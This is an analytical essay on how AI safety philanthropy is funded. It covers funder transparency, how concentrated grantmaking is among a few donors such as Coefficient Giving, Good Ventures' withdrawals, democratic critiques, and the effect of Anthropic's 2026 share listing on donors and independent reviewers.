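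Applicants also lose out when funders don't explain their decisions. Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals, and PauseAI US and critics of Coefficient Giving can only argue about why PauseAI US has no grant. People can guess wrong, as Habryka did about Redwood. Open Philanthropy sent its surveys to grantees, so the results can't show how much an explanation would have helped rejected applicants.

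Funders can fairly object that individual feedback takes time and starts arguments, and that a public refusal can hurt someone's chances elsewhere. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a recommendation for one researcher, saying that it found his public statements objectionable, which gave him the reason but also revealed it to other funders. Funders could avoid exposing applicants this way by publishing the most common reasons for rejection and how often each applied, without names. The LTFF did something similar in 2023 when it published fictional examples of borderline grants, from which an applicant could learn more than from a list of winners.

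Critics also say that mistakes last longer when nobody outside can see them. The best documented case is the LTFF's 2019 round. Readers could object to Habryka's grant to his housemate because Habryka had described it, and the fund published draft rules on conflicts of interest the next year. The criticism may not have caused the rules, but a database entry with only a name and an amount would have given readers nothing to object to. Managers might prefer such entries because Habryka and his colleagues got scathing comments for his candor.

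Evidence that grantees are afraid to criticise their funders is harder to find, since frightened people don't usually say so in public. The known cases point both ways. Transformer printed an accusation against Coefficient Giving, its main funder, but a recommender said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had suggested waiting before writing publicly about a problem. Fear can matter even if only some grantees feel it, because most people who know how the grants work depend on them, and people who could criticise freely mostly lack the facts.

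That weakens Karnofsky's claim that public explanations bring little useful criticism. He was probably right about casual readers, and he relied on specialists to correct him. But in AI safety, many of the specialists are his former organisation's grantees. Sempere produced the only systematic review of the LTFF's early grants, working from public information and a few enquiries, and he could not assess more than a third of the money. A careful outsider with better records might provide more useful criticism than a large number of blog comments.

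### What a public database can add

Manifund also runs Trace, which combines grant records from many funders. *Announcing Trace* reports that at launch it held more than 4,500 grants dating back to 2003, worth $2.8 billion in total, from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Its makers built it because they kept having to work out who had funded whom and when. Anyone can download the data or submit a correction.

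Trace is most useful for studying grantees, because it can show how much of an organisation's income comes from one source, as it does for the Tarbell Center. A single funder's list shows only what that funder paid. Trace also draws on tax filings and grantees' own announcements, so it can include grants that a funder has not listed.

Trace can't include grants that neither the funder nor the recipient has disclosed, and it doesn't record funders' private reasons or most refusals. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that some totals are guesses. Trace estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million since 2023, but can itemise only 9% of that. Manifund marks such figures as estimates, and they are more useful than blanks, but anyone who adds up the columns will be combining actual payments with estimates.

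Any database of this kind also inherits the delays and errors of the lists it copies. A user of a similar site, the *EA Grants Database*, noticed that recent grants from Coefficient Giving were missing, which was easy to see because one of the funder's own public pages listed them. The site's maintainer soon replied that the problem should be fixed.

*We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a database that is meant to record projects before anyone funds them and let people vouch for them. If enough applicants use it, outsiders will be able to compare funded projects with unfunded ones and check a few years later whether the funders chose well. Applicants with sensitive plans will stay away, and people who would be embarrassed to fail publicly may too.

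## How few people decide, and what follows

The four largest effective altruist funders moved about $525 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving accounted for 76% of it. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the squares. A single funder would score 1 and four equal funders would score 0.25, while these four score 0.60. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 0.18 is highly concentrated.

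### What the score leaves out

The score is based on Manifund's estimates of $400 million for Coefficient Giving, $60 million for Longview, $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $30 million for Macroscopic. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million instead lowers the score to 0.57.

Some money may be counted in two rows, though Manifund doubts that this changes the overall picture. If Coefficient Giving and Longview both counted the same $30 million, removing it from Longview's total would raise the score to 0.67, while removing it from Coefficient Giving's would lower it to 0.58.

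The projections for 2026 depend heavily on Longview. Manifund first expected it to move $350 million, but lowered that to $200 million in a later edition of the same bulletin.

| Year and assumption | Coefficient Giving's share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2026, Longview at $350M | 68% | 0.52 |
| 2026, Longview at $200M | 75% | 0.59 |
| 2026, Longview at $200M, OpenAI Foundation added at $250M | 63% | 0.45 |

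Macroscopic's projected $100 million includes investments and animal welfare, so the 2026 scores are probably a little too low. The last row looks better mainly because of a foundation that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and critics of OpenAI can hardly count on that foundation for money.

The score also treats each funder as one decision-maker. Coefficient Giving has about 70 staff working on AI safety, not all of them grantmakers, and they don't always agree. But the funders hire from the same small group. Hazell, for example, was leaving Coefficient Giving for another funder, the Astralis Foundation, when he wrote *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). He estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, though he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. If he is right, they directed an average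 of roughly $9–18 million each in 2025.

### How concentration does harm

One danger is that everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose each funder misjudges what the field needs by a random amount, independently of the others. The score is then the variance of the field's overall error as a fraction of the variance with a single funder. At a score of 0.60, the typical error is 77% as large as a single funder's. With four equal funders, it would be 50%.

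But funders who read the same forecasts and call the same experts will share some of their errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, splitting the money equally among four funders only reduces the typical error to 79% of a single funder's. Getting today's four funders to think independently would reduce it at least as much, even with their unequal budgets.

Applicants may also change their plans to suit the largest funder. Hazell describes grantmakers suggesting new hires, reshaping budgets and urging applicants to be more ambitious. This can greatly improve a project, but he also found that applicants can give a badly worded email more weight than the grantmaker intended. Applicants with several possible funders can ignore bad advice, but few will ignore it when it comes from a funder with three quarters of the money. Outsiders rarely notice what is lost, because applicants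 don't submit the proposals they gave up on.

Other donors may take a refusal to mean that a project is weak. But Coefficient Giving's staff have said that a good organisation might still need money because it wants a wider range of donors, because it received a grant too recently for another review, or because the staff have not got to it yet. Hazell saw proposals fail because nobody had time to assess them, even though they plausibly met the standard.

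Suppose 40 of 100 applicants are good, and a funder with enough time would accept 30 of the good ones and six of the others. Only 16% of the applicants it refused would be good. If the funder has time to accept only half of those 36, chosen at random, 30% of the applicants it refuses are good. A donor who took every refusal as a considered judgment would underestimate the share of good applicants among those refused by almost half.

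The last danger is a sudden loss of money. If Coefficient Giving had cut $40 million from its 2025 total, the other three funders would have had to give 32% more to replace it. That is a lot to find at short notice, especially for projects they had not chosen.

### Good Ventures' withdrawals

In *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Berger announced that Good Ventures would leave a handful of areas and, by default, not enter new ones in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, but cuts of that size can remove most of a small field's income. Berger apologised to the grantees for the surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk".

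Neither organisation published a list of the areas. One reader named wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare, gene editing and digital minds (research on whether AI systems could matter morally). Habryka said that Lightcone Infrastructure could no longer get a grant even though it works on AI safety. He thought the new policy was closer to a blacklist of people, methods and conclusions than to a shorter list of causes.

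Moskovitz explained his reasons in the comments. Every extra area added stress and took energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time but was not convinced it should get money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. People also blamed him for things he had not chosen. Some in San Francisco associated him with a controversial district attorney, Chesa Boudin, because a group that got a grant in 2019 later supported Boudin, though Moskovitz said he had not even voted for him.

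He had also disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment by default, and he did not have time to check every grant himself. Tuna has since said that the couple trust the experts they hire, but in 2024 the couple's doubts led them to overrule those experts across whole fields.

Habryka suspected that the couple were mainly protecting their reputation. Moskovitz thought this described the downsides too narrowly. Another reader pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press had been about work Good Ventures would keep funding. Moskovitz agreed that the criticism would continue, but expected less of it if he funded fewer things. A private donor can reasonably prefer this, but it is also a reason for a field not to depend on such a donor.

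The decision seems to have affected people who had lost no money. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report of a chilling effect, said he had not intended it, and promised to reduce it if he could. Habryka also said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him for years from working on the SFF and Lightspeed Grants, which he hoped would diversify funding. A reader objected that Tallinn was already paying for these, so money from Open Philanthropy would have made them less independent. Habryka replied that he had only wanted help with development and running costs.

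Another reader suggested that Good Ventures give an independent organisation a single large sum and let it choose the grants. Moskovitz had proposed something similar, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. The Boudin affair suggests the team was right, but an endowment would have protected grantees if he changed his mind again.

Good Ventures later reversed part of the decision. An October 2025 update to the post said it was again open to funding work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, and a few smaller areas. The change on right-of-centre grants matters for AI safety because Coefficient Giving wants support from both parties, and its main donor's preferences had limited whom it could fund on the right.

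Other funders supported some of the same work. Macroscopic funds work on AI welfare, and a Manifund regrantor gave Lightcone $50,000. It is unclear how much of the lost money other funders replaced. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research in one of the areas that Good Ventures left, was still operating in November 2026. Its director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

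One commenter was fairly optimistic about the withdrawal, because the best abandoned projects might find donors who believed in them. Such donors would probably be more loyal. But this depends on such donors existing and on grantees surviving long enough to find them.

### Would more grantmakers help?

In a recruiting appeal in May 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI staff said that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. They said most of this money was held up because very few advisers could find and check projects. The staff were advertising jobs, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, but Hazell described the same problem after he had left.

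In an earlier account, Favaloro, who made technical research grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the work back. But when the staff looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. If that is still true, new grantmakers will be most useful for starting projects and improving weak ones.

Hiring new grantmakers at Coefficient Giving would probably increase the concentration. Suppose ten new grantmakers each direct $30 million in grants a year. If they all join Coefficient Giving, its expected total for 2026 rises to $1.3 billion and the concentration score rises from 0.52 to 0.58, using Longview's higher projection. If they start an independent fund with the same $300 million, the score falls to 0.39.

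Starting a separate fund is harder because new grantmakers need experienced managers, and a donor may not trust ten strangers with $300 million. New grantmakers within Coefficient Giving would also bring new opinions, and the single sign-off gives them real influence, but they would still depend on the same main donor. When Good Ventures left an area in 2024, hiring another program officer for it would not have brought the money back. Hazell says that donors' preferences sometimes stop grantmakers from funding work they think is good, although this was not a big problem for him.

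### The democratic objection

Some critics object to the concentration even if the grants are good. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were unfit for purpose and might even increase harm. In the 2024 version, they say that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach defines existential risk as the loss of an enormous amount of future value and assumes that humanity should use technology to transform itself. They think most people don't hold these values, and that the approach suits elites who are helping to create the risks.

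This objection is weaker for AI safety than for the study of existential risk as a whole. Most Americans in the Politico poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and a donor can care about that risk for the sake of people alive today. The objection is stronger for the choice of remedies. People who hope AI will transform human life would usually rather make it safe than not build it. A representative group of citizens might prefer to stop building it, and very little of the money goes to groups that campaign for that.

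*Doing EA Better*, an anonymous essay published in 2023, makes a related complaint from inside the movement. Its authors expected many effective altruists to agree with much of it, but thought that saying so in public would endanger people's careers and chances of future funding. They stayed anonymous for the same reason.

*How democratic is Effective Altruism really* adds that the movement poorly represents the world's population and argues that being undemocratic will make it less effective. This fits the point about shared errors, since people from the same few countries and universities are likely to have the same blind spots, however carefully they reason.

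Political theorists raise similar objections to philanthropy in general. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich describes large foundations as private power that is accountable to neither voters nor customers, and that taxpayers subsidise through donors' tax deductions. He still defends foundations that use their freedom for long, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid. The first AI safety grants fit that defence well, because few other funders would have paid for them. The defence is harder to apply to spending of $1 billion a year, some of which goes to efforts to change the law.

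The funders' defenders can reply that choosing grants takes expertise, since few voters could say whether a method for monitoring AI agents deserves $2 million. But experts in machine learning have no special authority on how much risk society should accept in return for faster progress. A panel of citizens could advise on that question and leave the choice of grants to the staff.

Voting on each grant would also be slow. The SFF takes six to eight months with only 12 recommenders. Voting once a year on broad priorities would cause much less delay.

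Another reply is that the money belongs to the donors. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* accepts giving the community a say in EA Funds as a reasonable compromise, but describes asking donors to hand over a large share of their money as a much more aggressive demand. Donors who lost control might give less. The compromise would now change very little in AI safety, though, because EA Funds started the Transformative AI Fund with only $0.9 million.

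Longview's public fund has many donors, but only a handful of people decide its grants. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, 2,171 people gave it $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690 each, and Longview's staff chose the grants. Letting these donors elect one member of the committee would have been a low-risk experiment, since nobody would have lost control of a fortune.

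Concentration also has a practical argument in its favor, which is that a dominant funder can hold back projects that would embarrass the whole movement, as one commenter on Good Ventures' withdrawal noted. FTX's rapid spending showed what could happen when a new donor was less careful. This power helps if the dominant funder judges well which projects are harmful, but the funder can also use it to block projects that are merely embarrassing.

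The best reply to the critics is that applicants can go elsewhere. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the SFF and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among its main supporters. Having several funders is good protection against losing one, but it is weaker than it looks because almost all of the Georgetown center's money came from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was formerly called.

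*A libertarian socialist's view on how EA can improve* dismissed finding more donors as an "obviously intractable solution", since the movement was not turning large donors away. It instead asked funders to publish their reasons for every grant within about a month. Publishing reasons would still help, but by the end of 2026 it had begun to look likely that there would be many more large donors.

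### Anthropic's new donors

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock.

The Turkish newspaper Takvim reports in *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) that the founders' pledges are not legally binding, according to the company's own listing documents. Many of the 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some insiders could sell part of their holdings immediately, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold over $280 million worth. Ben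 Morton Wright, a philanthropy consultant, told the British magazine Spear's before the listing that he had seen no hard evidence of billions being committed.

Employees may also put money into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give them an immediate tax deduction and can hold the money for years before they choose the recipients. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic's staff could have up to $60 billion in such accounts after the listing.

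The amount that will go to AI safety is also unknown. More than 60 current and former employees have promised 10% of their income to charity through Giving What We Can, but donations under that pledge can also go to global health and animal welfare. If the founders keep their promises and spend a tenth of the $112 billion on AI safety over ten years, they will spend about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

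The effect of the seven founders' giving on concentration would depend almost entirely on who advises them. If each gave $160 million a year on their own judgment, the 2026 concentration score would fall from 0.52 to 0.19. If they all followed Coefficient Giving's advice, it would rise to 0.68.

Coefficient Giving invites anyone who wants to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, though Berger doesn't expect it to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role". Transformer expects Longview, Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project to benefit as well. Shorb has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more. But some Anthropic employees also invite charities to the company's offices for help planning their giving, and donors can use Lightcone Commons to choose their own evaluators or projects.

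Donors who act separately may still think alike, because many of them learned about AI risk from the same books and friends, and they work for the same company. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) complains that effective altruists believe they know better than everyone else where their riches should go, though he acknowledges that other wealthy people also give to their favourite causes. The greater worry is that these donors made their money from the technology their grants are supposed to make safe, a point the Swedish business site Dagens PS makes in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

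Anthropic's safety policy, for example, calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer who owns no shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do. If a critical report lowered the share price by 1%, the founders' pledges would lose about $1.1 billion. Most donors probably wouldn't punish a reviewer for that, but the reviewer might still hesitate to criticize the company.

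### If AI shares fall

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on how investors value AI companies. Anthropic's first days of trading showed how quickly that value can change. Its shares opened at $111.50, which made the founders' pledges worth about $150 billion. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports a low of $75.61 on November 24, at which the pledges were worth about $102 billion. The shares closed that day at $81.91.

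A crash in the value of AI companies would affect some existing funders more than others. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was a small part of his fortune in 2025, although most of the rest came from Facebook, whose parent company Meta is also spending heavily on AI. Tallinn and Macroscopic own Anthropic shares too. A crash that hit Anthropic hardest would therefore hurt the newer and smaller sources of money most and leave the field more dependent on Coefficient Giving.

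The damage would also depend on why the shares fell. If AI progress stalled, donors would have less money but also more time, as Tallinn's investment policy assumes. But shares can fall while the technology keeps advancing. The Straits Times lists rising interest rates and cheaper rival models, which anyone can download and adapt, among the threats to Anthropic's share price. If those models took Anthropic's customers, powerful AI would spread to more users and developers while the donors who fund scrutiny of it had less money.

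FTX's bankruptcy forced some charities to return its money, but Kaufman, whom Transformer interviewed, expects that a crash would not force charities to return gifts of legitimately earned shares. Donors could reduce the remaining risk by selling shares soon after their restrictions end and paying grantees several years in advance. For an organisation that investigates AI companies, two years' expenses in the bank would be worth more than a larger pledge in Anthropic stock.
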